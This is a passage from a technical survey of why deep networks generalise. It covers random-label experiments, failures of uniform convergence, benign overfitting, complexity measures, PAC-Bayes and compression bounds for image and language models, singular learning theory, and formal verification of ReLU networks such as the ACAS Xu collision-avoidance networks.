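| Small version of the Toronto network | 1.39 million | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

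Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. The networks also fitted images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network learned 95.2% of more than a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

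A bound that depends only on the class of functions has the same value for true and random labels. With random labels, the gap between training and test error is about 90 percentage points, so the bound must be at least that large for true labels too. Rademacher complexity leads to the same conclusion, because it measures how well the class fits random labels and is close to its maximum here. The standard definition of uniform stability, which limits how much replacing one training example can change the result, does not depend on the labels either, so the same argument applies.

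A network doesn't have to be large to fit arbitrary labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 weights. The network first projects every image onto a single direction, which gives n different numbers. It has one ReLU for each number, which switches on just below it. The output weights can then be set in increasing order of these numbers, each fitting one image's label without changing the outputs for the earlier images.

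Small Inception reached 85.8% without regularisation and 89.1% with weight decay and randomly cropped images, so most of its success did not come from regularisation confining training to a simpler class. On ImageNet, the larger Inception still fitted 91% of random labels with weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Regularisation did stop the small Toronto network from fitting random labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes more generally that the learning algorithm lacks a simple model class and generalises well anyway.

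The experiment does not rule out bounds that depend on the trained weights. For instance, fitting random labels might require larger weights than fitting true labels. Much of the work after 2016 therefore aimed to identify the smaller set of functions that gradient descent reaches on real data.

### When the reachable functions are still too many

Nagarajan and Kolter first tested how such bounds change with more data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using one example per update. Test error fell as n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training examples, but the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With 16 times as much data, the error would fall by a factor of about 3.3 while the bounds would rise by a factor of at least 6.6. The bounds scaled better with larger batches, so this growth is not universal.

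They then built a case in which uniform convergence provably fails, and it uses a one-step model. Each input has a signal part, 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of squared length 1/n. The rest is a noise vector z with very many random coordinates and a squared length of about 32. One pass of gradient descent from zero gives the weights

w_signal = 2nu and w_noise = y₁z₁ + … + yₙzₙ

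With 1,000 training examples and a million noise coordinates, the signal contributes 4y to the output on a new input. The noise contributes a random amount of size about 1, because the new noise vector is nearly at right angles to all the old ones. The classifier therefore misclassifies fewer than one in 10,000 new inputs. On a training input, the example's own noise vector adds about 32y, for a total near 36y.

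If we reverse the sign of every noise vector in the training set and keep the labels, the output becomes about 4y − 32y = −28y. The classifier therefore gets every example in this mirrored dataset wrong. Yet the mirrored dataset is exactly as likely as the original, because the noise is symmetric.

This makes uniform convergence fail even in its most favourable form, which excludes every function that training doesn't reach and up to a quarter of all possible datasets. At least one dataset and its mirror image will both remain. The function learned from the first has almost no test error but 100% error on the second, so any bound on the gap between these errors that holds for both datasets must be close to 100%. The bound is this large even though all the reachable functions that Nagarajan and Kolter consider here have tiny test errors.

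Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLUs, trained to tell apart points on two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified every point, although its test error was small and kept falling with more training data. This result is empirical, since nobody has a formula for the trained weights. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple at large scale but has many tiny distortions near the training data.

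The result does not contradict the classical theorem that a class is learnable only if uniform convergence holds for it. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that the theorem is about learning under every data distribution, whereas the puzzle concerns one algorithm on one distribution. The construction also rules out only two-sided bounds, which must cover functions that do worse on the training set than on new data as well as those that do better. Nagarajan's later *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) repeats that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation.

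Two replies kept uniform convergence but applied it differently. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, compare the learned function f with a better-behaved substitute g:

gap(f) = [test(f) − test(g)] + [test(g) − train(g)] + [train(g) − train(f)]

Uniform convergence is needed only to bound the middle term. In linear regression with noisy labels, g is the fit to the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. The other two terms have to be calculated separately, which is possible in this case because the solution has a formula.

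Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, consider only functions with zero error on the training set. This rules out the troublesome pairing of a function with a mirrored dataset that it gets entirely wrong, since the function does not fit that dataset. For linear regression on Gaussian inputs, they prove that every function with zero training error and weights of norm at most B has an expected squared error of at most about B²R²/n, where R² is now the average squared length of an input. The lack of an extra constant factor matters because, with noisy labels, the best possible error is the noise variance, and a bound twice too large could never show that a model approaches it. It is not known whether a similarly tight result holds for deep networks.

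### Harmless overfitting in linear regression

In classical theory, a model with enough capacity to fit noise is expected to predict badly. Its test error should follow a U-shaped curve, falling as the model grows and then rising as it begins to overfit. In double descent, test error peaks when the model is just large enough to fit the training data, then falls again as the model grows further.

Linear regression shows this without any depth. For n examples, p independent Gaussian features and label noise of variance σ², the noise adds on average

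σ²p/(n − p − 1) if p < n − 1, and σ²n/(p − n − 1) if p > n + 1

to the test error of the least-squares fit, or of the smallest-norm fit when many are perfect. With 200 examples, the added error is about σ² at 100 features, 21σ² at 190, 22σ² at 210, σ² again at 400 and 0.11σ² at 2,000. Near 200 features there is essentially one way to fit the labels, and it often needs huge weights. With more features there are many ways, and the smallest-norm fit can spread the noise thinly.

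Spreading out the noise isn't enough for good predictions, because equally strong features also spread out the signal, which is then lost. Bartlett and colleagues (2020) worked out when overfitting is harmless, or "benign". A few strong directions must carry the signal, and a very large number of weak ones must absorb the noise.

Suppose there are 200 examples, one useful feature of variance 1, and 20,000 irrelevant features of variance 0.0001. The smallest-norm solution fits every noisy label exactly, but its expected error is about 1.5% above the noise variance, which is the lowest error any model can achieve. Together, the irrelevant features act like a mild weight penalty on the useful one. They also let the solution fit the noise along directions in which new inputs have very small components, much as w_noise does in Nagarajan and Kolter's classifier.

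Something similar can happen with real data. Zhang and colleagues fitted a kernel machine exactly to the MNIST training set, and it misclassified 1.2% of test digits. Adding regularisation did not help. Yet a Gaussian kernel can fit any labels on distinct inputs, so capacity bounds would have failed for it too. Andrew Gordon Wilson has used such parallels to argue that generalisation in deep networks is less mysterious than people often suppose.

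### What composition adds

Having more weights than examples is therefore enough to make bounds over the whole model class vacuous, produce double descent and allow harmless overfitting. But one-step models still have a formula for the function that training selects. As in kernel regression, gradient descent starting from zero ends at a weighted sum of the training examples' feature vectors. If those vectors are linearly independent, only one such sum fits all the labels. This is the solution with the smallest norm, so theorists can calculate its error directly without considering the other solutions.

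This shortcut does not work when layers are composed. The features change during training, so their strong and weak directions are not known in advance, and no general formula gives the final weights. A theorist can instead prove a bound that covers all networks of a certain size, but that bound includes the product over layers.

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, replace the product with a sum. Apart from constants and logarithms, their bound on the gap for fully connected networks is

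√((1/n) Σ (width in + width out) × (effective dimension of the layer's input features))

where the sum runs over the layers and the effective dimension is roughly the number of directions that the features use. Five layers of width 1,000 with 10 directions each give a sum of 100,000, so ten million examples would bring the expression down to 0.1. That is a vast improvement on 10¹⁵, but 50,000 examples would still leave it above 1. In Li and Xu's experiments, larger networks often compressed their features into fewer directions, which lowers the bound. The version they prove unconditionally depends on the unknown data distribution. The version that uses only training data needs a further condition, and they leave open how to verify it.

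Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, try to extend the idea of harmless noise to networks whose features change. They follow the tangent kernel throughout training and prove that errors in directions where training made no progress cannot affect any test prediction. This result is exact for noise the network has not fitted, but for noise it has fitted, they need further assumptions about how updates from different batches average out. The calculation also depends on the path training took, so it cannot predict the outcome beforehand.

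### Testing complexity measures

A vacuous bound might still contain a quantity that is larger for networks with larger generalisation gaps. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 40 such measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. The main experiment varied seven settings, including depth, width and learning rate, with three values for each. The networks were trained to nearly the same loss, and each measure was scored on how well its ranking of them matched their ranking by actual gap, from −1 for exactly the reverse order to 1 for perfect agreement.

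| Measure | All networks | Only depth changes |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | −0.25 | −0.91 |
| Bound with product of spectral norms | −0.54 | −0.91 |
| Norm of all weights | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| Sharpness, adjusted for weight size | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Actual gap plus small random errors | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The VC dimension and the spectral bound both rise with depth, but the deeper networks in this experiment usually had smaller generalisation gaps. The path norm, which sums the product of the squared weights along each path from input to output, tracked the gap much better, as did sharpness, defined here as how little the weights can move before the training error rises noticeably.

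These scores are averages, and Dziugaite and colleagues objected that a theory should not fail badly in any of the situations it is meant to cover. They compared 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments and looked at each measure's worst case. For every measure, there was at least one kind of change where it always predicted the wrong direction for generalisation error. Most measures could predict the effect of more training data, but all of them had difficulty predicting the effects of width and depth.

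Some measures also change when the network's performance doesn't. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a 50-layer ResNet on small pictures of clothing. With one standard optimiser, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell as the training set grew. With another, Adam, it was about 0.1 at the same learning rate and above 100,000 at a tenth of that rate, yet test error barely changed. Zhang and Louis also proved that, for networks whose output doesn't depend on the overall scale of their weights, two training schedules can give identical predictions at every step while the weights differ enormously in size.

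The same weakness exists in one-step classifiers. Doubling w changes no prediction, so a small norm cannot itself cause low error. Dziugaite and colleagues describe the small norm as a by-product of how the SVM and the data interact. It is informative about error only while that interaction stays the same.

Combining a measure of sharpness with one of complexity helps to some extent. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried sixteen such pairs, and suitable pairs accounted for much of the variation in generalisation across a range of settings. Some failures remained, and it is unclear whether better measurements would remove them or a third factor is missing.

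### Limits on any measure

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, proved that no measure of a broad type can be accurate in every case. Suppose a model family can label d points in every possible way, and the training set contains half of those points. Someone has to estimate a learned function's error over all d points, given only the function and the training set it fits. The function might be the true rule, with an error of zero, or it might be right on the training half and no better than guessing on the rest, with an error of about 1/4. The training set and function can be the same in both cases, so any estimate must be off by about 1/8 or more in at least one of them.

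The theorem covers any bound that uses only the training set, the learned function and the model family. Gastpar and colleagues argue that this includes VC and norm-based bounds, and perhaps some PAC-Bayes and compression bounds. PAC-Bayes bounds rely on a network's tolerance of random changes, and compression bounds rely on how short a description of the network can be.

Knowing the training algorithm helps in estimating error, but it is not enough. An algorithm might favour certain parity functions and pick one of them whenever it fits the data. If there are fewer examples than bits, a parity function outside the favoured set may fit the same data. The algorithm's error is then 0 if the parity it picked is the true one and 1/2 if the other is, and we cannot tell which from the training set. In general, an algorithm that does well on some rules because of such a bias cannot also have an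 accurate error estimate for every rule.

These theorems do not depend on composition and apply equally to a linear classifier with more than twice as many features as examples. To avoid these limits, a bound must assume something about the data distribution, or assume that the algorithm lacks the kind of bias that the second theorem relies on. A held-out test set also avoids them, because it supplies new data. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers may not mind a bound that is loose for unnatural data, because they can compare the bound with the network's test error.

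## Explanations of generalisation based on simplicity

Capacity bounds fail for deep networks because they have to cover every function in the family, including those that memorise random labels. An alternative is to give each function its own bound, which is tight if the function has a short description and loose if it doesn't. The family can then be any size. For trained networks, this approach has produced upper bounds on test error that are below 100%, though usually for a compressed or randomised copy of the network.

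### Counting bits

Suppose a code, fixed before anyone sees the training data, describes each function with a string of bits. No string is the beginning of another, so a reader can tell where each description ends. This property guarantees that 2⁻ᵇ, where b is the length of a function's description, is at most 1 when summed over all functions.

For a function chosen in advance, the probability that test error exceeds training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Now choose a separate ε for each function, so that this probability equals δ × 2⁻ᵇ. The probabilities for all the functions then add up to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

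test error − training error ≤ √((b log 2 + log(1/δ))/(2n))

This includes the function that training picks, however it picks it. For a fixed confidence, the limit on the gap is of order √(b/n).

If a network trained on 50,000 images compresses to 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, the gap between its training and test error is at most 23.6 percentage points, with 99% confidence. The bound is tighter if the network makes no training errors, because a function with test error above ε gets all n training examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−nε). Dividing up δ in the same way then limits the test error to (b log 2 + log(1/δ))/n, which is 11.1% in this example.

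The general bound becomes vacuous at about 2.9 bits per training example, which is 18 kilobytes here. A million weights at 32 bits each take 4 megabytes, so someone has to compress them more than 200-fold for the bound to be useful.

Unlike the VC dimension, the bound distinguishes true labels from random ones. A random label with ten possible values carries 3.3 bits of information, so no code fixed in advance can describe a function that fits such labels using fewer than 3.3 bits per example on average. The bound is therefore vacuous, as it should be, for a network that has memorised random CIFAR-10 labels.

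Depth does not appear in the formula, so a deep network and a one-step model with descriptions of the same length get the same guarantee. The formula also has no product over layers, which is what makes norm-based bounds too loose to be useful for deep networks. The remaining difficulty is finding a short description and explaining why one exists.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

Many weights in a trained network can vary a good deal without changing its error, so a description that fixes each weight precisely wastes bits. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, give credit for this tolerance. They replace the single network with a distribution Q over weights, often a bell curve around the trained values, and draw a new network from Q for each prediction. A second distribution P, called the prior, takes the place of the code, and someone must fix it before seeing the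 data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

test(Q) ≤ train(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + log(n/δ))/(2(n − 1)))

where KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(Q/P) over weights drawn from Q. It measures how much information it takes to get from P to Q, and it replaces b log 2.

For a single weight, let P have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let Q have mean w and standard deviation s. Then

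KL(Q‖P) = ½(s² + w² − 1 − log s²)

A weight with trained value 1 takes about 10 bits to specify if it must be accurate to within 0.001, but only 1.2 bits if a spread of 0.5 does no harm. Networks in flat regions of the loss surface, where the weights can move without raising the loss much, therefore have better generalisation bounds.

### From handwritten digits to language models

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained the first error bounds below 100% for trained networks with far more weights than training examples. They sorted the MNIST digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and trained fully connected networks on 55,000 images in the usual way. Then they ran gradient descent on the bound, adjusting the mean and spread of every weight. They centred their prior on the random starting weights instead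 of zero, so a weight that had barely moved added almost nothing to the bound.

For a network with 471,000 weights, the divergence was about 7,400 bits, or roughly a sixtieth of a bit per weight. The formula above would give an error bound of 24.5%, and a tighter version of the same theorem gave 16.1%. Across six networks with up to 2.4 million weights, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. Training on random labels made the divergence 39 times larger and the bound vacuous.

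In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) used standard compression tools. They set most of the weights to zero, rounded the rest to a few shared values, and counted the network's tolerance of noise as a further reduction in size. This reduced LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, from 168 kilobytes to an effective size of 6 kilobytes, and a MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, from 6 megabytes to an effective 350 kilobytes. The compressed MobileNet was just small enough to give the first proven limit below 100% on ImageNet error. In a separate experiment, they pruned 56-layer ResNets trained on partly random labels. All the networks could lose half their weights with almost no effect on training accuracy, but with further pruning, accuracy fell sooner in those trained on more random labels.

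A 2022 paper by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues tightened the bounds for images. It proved an upper bound of 16.6% on CIFAR-10 error, but used some of the training images to shape the prior. With a prior fixed before seeing any data, the bound was above 50%.

Language models raise two further problems. Their logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so the theorems don't apply directly, but mixing a small share of uniform guessing into every prediction solves this. The tokens in a document also depend on one another, so n has to be the number of documents, which can be hundreds of times smaller than the number of weights.

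*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), also by Lotfi and colleagues, dealt with this through extreme compression. Its method, SubLoRA, allows only low-rank changes to the weight matrices and generates those changes from a much shorter list of learned numbers. In a follow-up, the group counted tokens instead of documents and considered how the loss would change if each next token were drawn again after the same context. This makes n far larger, but the guarantee then covers new continuations of the training contexts, not new documents.

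Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, sharpened the token-level bound. Their limit on the gap is

C log V + Σ√C + √(2C) + rounding loss, with C ≈ (weights/tokens) × (bits per weight) × log 2

where V is the number of possible tokens and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The √(2C) term pays for mixing in the guesses. With 50,000 possible tokens, 20 training tokens per weight and 3 bits per weight, the four terms are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, a total of 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Training loss in such a model is about 2 nats, and uniform guessing scores about 11.

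| Model and task | Proved limit | Measured | Network that the limit covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 hidden units, two-class MNIST | 16.1% | 3.4% (original network 1.8%) | Randomised, and retrained to improve the bound |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 46% | About 1% | Pruned, rounded and randomised |
| MobileNet, ImageNet | 96.5% | About 40% | Pruned, rounded and randomised |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights, web text | 8.4 nats | About 3 nats for an ordinary GPT-2 | Compressed with SubLoRA |
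| Typical language model, 20 tokens per weight | 3.8 nats | About 2 nats | Rounded to 3 bits per weight, with guesses mixed in |

None of these limits applies to the network that ordinary training produces. The difference between that network and the compressed one is small for the last model, because rounding raises the loss by only about 0.1 nats. It is large for GPT-2, where compression severely harms performance, according to Finzi and colleagues.

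Finzi and colleagues tested their bound on the Pythia models, a public family with a known training set, using 4 bits per weight. The bound fell as the models grew, mainly because the loss varied less and rounding did less harm. They also bounded the information in a model by taking the loss on each token when the model first saw it, subtracting the final model's loss, and adding up the differences. This sum grew only roughly as the square root of the number of weights, so C should fall in larger models. At Pythia's sizes, though, simply counting bits still gave the better bound.

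These results are more useful for explaining generalisation than for guarding against poor generalisation. When a language model trains on each token only once, the text is new throughout training, so the loss just before each update is already a fair measure of performance on new data.

### Wilson's case that deep learning is not mysterious

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues from such bounds that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did." His recipe for a good learner is a very flexible family of functions with a preference for simple ones. He illustrates it with a polynomial of degree 150 and the penalty

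γw₁² + γ²w₂² + γ³w₃² + …, with γ > 1

where wⱼ multiplies xʲ. The higher powers are available but expensive. The polynomial fits a straight line with a straight line, uses more powers if the data call for them, and can still fit pure noise exactly. It is a one-step model, yet it can fit noise and also generalise, the combination that seemed so puzzling in deep networks. Wilson makes the same case for double descent, and shows that a Gaussian process, a probabilistic relative of kernel regression, reproduces the experiment with partly random CIFAR-10 labels.

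Adding weights can therefore make a model simpler in the relevant sense. Wilson cites evidence that larger networks, once trained, can be compressed into smaller files than networks with fewer weights, and that larger language models are more strongly biased towards simple sequences. He still thinks deep networks are unusual in other ways, above all in learning their own features.

The argument refutes the claim that no existing theory can accommodate these networks. It is weaker as an explanation, because the bounds show that a particular trained network is simple but not why training found a simple one. The smallest-norm formula gives the reason only for one-step models, and Wilson calls it an open question why larger deep networks tend toward simpler solutions. Finzi and colleagues also say that their argument shows that the complexity is low but not why.

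### Drawing weights at random

One possible reason networks learn simple functions is that many more settings of the weights produce simple functions than complicated ones. If so, the training algorithm may not need its own bias towards simplicity. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues tested this in 2022 by "guess and check", drawing random weights until a network fit the training data. That network did about as well on new data as one trained by stochastic gradient descent. Guessing is feasible only for very small training sets, since the expected number of draws can double with each extra two-class example.

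A short calculation shows why this can work. Let p be the probability that random weights produce the true function. A function with error above ε fits n noiseless examples with probability at most e^(−nε). Among the weights that fit, the share with error above ε is therefore at most e^(−nε)/p on average, and with probability 1 − δ the error of a random fitting network is at most

(log(1/p) + log(1/δ))/n

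This is the description-length bound for zero training error, with log(1/p) in place of b log 2. Even if only one random setting in 10¹⁰⁰ gives the true function, 10,000 examples bring the error below 2.4% with 99% confidence.

It remains to show that p isn't far smaller still. Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved this in 2024 for cases where a small network can compute the target and the weights take only a limited set of values. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended the proof to continuous weights. They place the small network inside the large one and give all the other units strongly negative offsets, so that those units output zero. The weights leading out of them can then take any value. If the small network has width 10 and the large one has width 1,000, about 99% of the weights in each hidden layer are free in this way, and only the rest reduce p.

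For a small network of width w and depth d inside a large one of width W and depth D, Madhow and Wang prove that a random fitting network errs on at most about

w × W × D × d/n

of new inputs, leaving out logarithms and constants. An error here means missing the true value by more than a set tolerance. The factor d comes from composition. A slight change to the small network's weights can have an effect that grows exponentially with depth, so the weights must be exponentially precise. But precision enters p through a logarithm, which turns the exponential into a factor of d.

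The guarantee weakens quickly if some labels are wrong. If a share q of the labels is wrong and the network has width W, the limit is about Wq multiplied by further factors. For a network of width 1,000, the limit is therefore informative only if fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong.

Madhow and Wang acknowledge that nobody trains networks by guess and check, which means drawing random weights until some fit the training data. In 2021 Chris Mingard and colleagues compared how often stochastic gradient descent reached particular functions with estimates of how often random weights that fit the data would produce them. The two agreed well on small image tasks. But in 2025 Yotam Alexander and colleagues proved that for matrix factorisation, a simplified setting for studying networks, guess and check generalises worse as width grows and worse than gradient descent. It generalised better with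 greater depth.

Gradient descent does not always do as well as drawing a network at random from those that fit the training examples. A small network can compute the parity of 31 bits, so a large network drawn this way would probably compute parity correctly given enough examples, but Sutskever's training runs never learned to. More generally, if gradient descent always matched a random draw, it would efficiently learn networks that hide a secret, which the cryptographic results rule out if their assumptions hold. Simple functions may well occupy most of the parameter space, but gradient descent does not always find them.

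### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, measures this room exactly in the limit of many examples. It concerns Bayesian learning, which starts with a prior over weights and reweights each setting by how well it predicts the data. In classical statistics, a model with d parameters pays a penalty of

(d/2) × log n

on top of its loss summed over n examples. The reason is geometric. Near a bowl-shaped minimum, the weights with loss within ε of the best fill a volume proportional to ε^(d/2). Bayesian learning concentrates on weights within about 1/n of the best, whose share of the prior is therefore about n^(−d/2), and minus the logarithm of that share is the penalty.

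Many settings of a deep network's weights compute the same function, so the minima of its loss are usually not bowl-shaped. Watanabe proved that, in this case, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ, the learning coefficient, is at most d/2 for a network with d weights. He also proved that the Bayesian penalty for complexity becomes λ log n plus smaller terms, where n is the number of training examples.

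The two-weight model f(x) = w₂w₁x shows the difference. Suppose the target slope is zero, so that the loss is (w₁w₂)², and the prior is uniform on the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1. The share of the square with loss at most ε is

√ε × (1 + ½ log(1/ε))

The power of ε is 1/2, so λ = 1/2, half the classical value of d/2 = 1. For ε equal to one millionth, the share is 0.8%. If the loss were the bowl w₁² + w₂², the share would be 0.00008%, ten thousand times smaller. With a million examples, the penalty is 6.9 instead of the classical 13.8, and the extra logarithm in the volume lowers it by a further log log n, to about 4.3. If the target slope is nonzero, the solutions form a smooth curve and λ is still 1/2, but the volume has no extra logarithm.

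Repeating a step can lower λ much further. If a model applies the same weight ten times and the target is zero, the loss is w²⁰ and λ = 1/20. Half of the weights between −1 and 1 then have a loss below one millionth. In these examples, composition gives the simplest functions a disproportionate share of the weights.

The theory also predicts sudden changes in which solution Bayesian learning favours as the number of examples, n, grows. Bayesian learning favours the region with the lowest value of n × loss + λ log n. Suppose a rough solution has λ = 10 and an accurate one has λ = 100, but the rough solution's loss is 0.01 higher. Bayesian learning favours the rough solution up to about 104,000 examples and the accurate one after that.

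For real networks, λ has to be estimated. In 2023, Edmund Lau, Daniel Murfet and colleagues proposed a method that randomly varies the weights near their trained values and measures the average rise in loss. The estimate is that rise multiplied by n/log n. The method recovered the known values for deep linear networks, and for trained nonlinear networks it usually gives a small fraction of d/2. Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob found lower values in networks that had learned a general rule for modular addition than in networks that had memorised answers. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked the estimate in a small language model and found that it changed in stages that matched the appearance of new abilities, such as predicting common word pairs. Einar Urdshals and colleagues reported in 2025 that the estimate closely follows how far the weights can be compressed in the Pythia models,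 which connects it to the description-length bounds.

The estimates depend on how the random wandering is set up, and they can't be checked for large nonlinear networks, where the true λ is unknown. They are better evidence about which of two similar networks is simpler than about the true λ of either.

Watanabe's theorems are also about a different kind of learner. Bayesian learning weighs every region by its volume, while gradient descent follows one path and may never come near the largest region. The theorems let the number of examples n grow while the network stays fixed, but many image classifiers have more weights than examples. The expected gap of about λ/n is for predictions averaged over the Bayesian distribution, and a single setting of the weights can do much worse. The predicted changes happen as the amount of data grows. Training on a fixed dataset can go through similar stages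 over time, as it does in deep linear networks, but the Bayesian result doesn't imply this.

### Two theories from 2026

Litman and Guo study gradient descent directly. Besides their result on unfitted noise, they prove that for squared loss, multiplying the change in training outputs by a matrix computed from the tangent kernel gives the exact change in test outputs, even if the kernel changes greatly. In their experiment, the kernel changed by up to 4.8 times its original size, and the predicted and actual changes in test outputs had a correlation of 0.991. But computing the matrix requires the kernel between training and test inputs throughout the run.

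Their account of noise that the network has fitted comes closer to a reason for generalisation. Over training time T, real signal pushes test predictions in a consistent direction and builds up in proportion to T. Noise builds up only as

T/√n + √(ηT/b)

where η is the learning rate and b is now the batch size. With T = 100, n = 10,000, η = 0.01 and b = 100, that is about 1.1 against 100, leaving out constants. The proof assumes that replacing two training examples changes the relevant gradients by only about 1/n. Establishing that kind of stability is usually the hard part of a generalisation proof. The theory also requires a network that is smooth in its weights, which excludes ReLUs, and a batch that is independent of earlier training, which is no longer true once the data repeat.

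Litman and Guo derive a training rule from this analysis. It updates a weight only if the square of its average gradient over the batch exceeds the variance of that gradient divided by b − 1. With this rule, a small transformer trained on modular division reached 95% accuracy on unseen problems after 5,950 steps instead of 29,450. The result suggests that distinguishing signal from noise is useful, but it doesn't test the assumption about stability.

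Li and Xu return to volume. Their starting point is the prior probability P of all functions within a distance ε of the trained one, and their bound on the gap is, up to constants and a small confidence term,

ε + √(log(1/P)/n)

with whatever ε makes it smallest. If the only function that close is the trained one itself, log(1/P) is its description length. A larger neighbourhood gives credit for tolerance, as PAC-Bayes does, but the guarantee covers the trained network itself, with no random noise added.

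Li and Xu compute P for a deep network with a prior that picks, for each layer, the number of directions its input features use, then the directions, and then weights within them. This produces their sum over layers. To compute the bound from the training set alone, they assume that features on new data are not much stronger than on training data in the directions the network uses, and are negligible in the others. This assumption has to hold at every layer and for all the weight settings the theorem covers.

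In their experiments on MNIST, widening a network from 6 million to 115 million weights lowered its measured complexity from 64 million to 48 million. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet with 110 layers had a complexity of 2.6 million, compared with 8.8 million for one with 20 layers. The deeper ResNet also had the smaller generalisation gap, so the trend is in the right direction. But the complexities are still far too large for a guarantee. With n = 60,000 MNIST images, √(complexity/n) is about 28 even for the widest network, while its measured gap was 0.02 (2 percentage points).

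## Verifying a trained network over a range of inputs

Even a tight bound on the generalisation gap limits only average error. Ruling out a wrong answer anywhere in a range of inputs requires a certificate for the particular trained network. A certificate takes the weights as given, so it needs no theory of convexity, capacity or simplicity, but the composition of layers still makes it hard to compute.

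### The exact answer for one step

If each of d inputs may move by at most ε, the score w·x of a one-step model can change by at most

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

and some allowed change reaches this limit exactly. With w = (3, −1, 2) and ε = 0.1, the score can change by 0.6. If it starts at 0.7, it stays positive for every allowed input. If it starts at 0.5, changing the inputs by (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1) makes it negative. One sum therefore gives either a proof or a counterexample.

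The sum grows with the number of inputs, so even linear models can be easy to fool. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 numbers. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and every number changes by one brightness level (1/255 of the full range), the score can change by up to 5.9.

### Why one ReLU layer makes the problem hard

If every ReLU stays on or stays off over the whole range of inputs, the network is linear there and the formula still works. A unit that can switch is called unstable, and it splits the problem into two cases. With k unstable units there can be 2ᵏ cases.

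Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A benchmark in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, illustrates that one hidden layer is enough to make the problem hard, by turning 3-SAT formulas into networks. Each input lies between 0 and 1 and stands for a variable, with 1 meaning true. For the clause "a or b or not c", the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The second output applies the tent map to each variable and adds the results. The tent map is zero only at 0 and 1, so requiring this output to be zero forces every variable to be 0 or 1. An input that makes the first output 1 and the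 second output 0 exists exactly when the formula can be true. A fast verifier would therefore also be a fast method for 3-SAT, which is itself NP-complete.

This is a worst-case result, and practical instances can be much easier. The benchmark has 100 such puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools in the 2026 competition solved all of them.

### Collision avoidance for aircraft

Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. The five inputs give the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and the five outputs score the possible advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Together the networks take up less than 3 megabytes and replace a 2-gigabyte table. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5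 million simulated encounters, but tests can't check every input in a continuous range.

The method, Reluplex, extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way to solve systems of linear constraints. It temporarily lets a ReLU's output differ from the value its input should produce, then corrects these mismatches one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after correcting the same ReLU five times.

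| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Distant, slower intruder: "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved | 8 hours and 3.5 hours |
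| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | |
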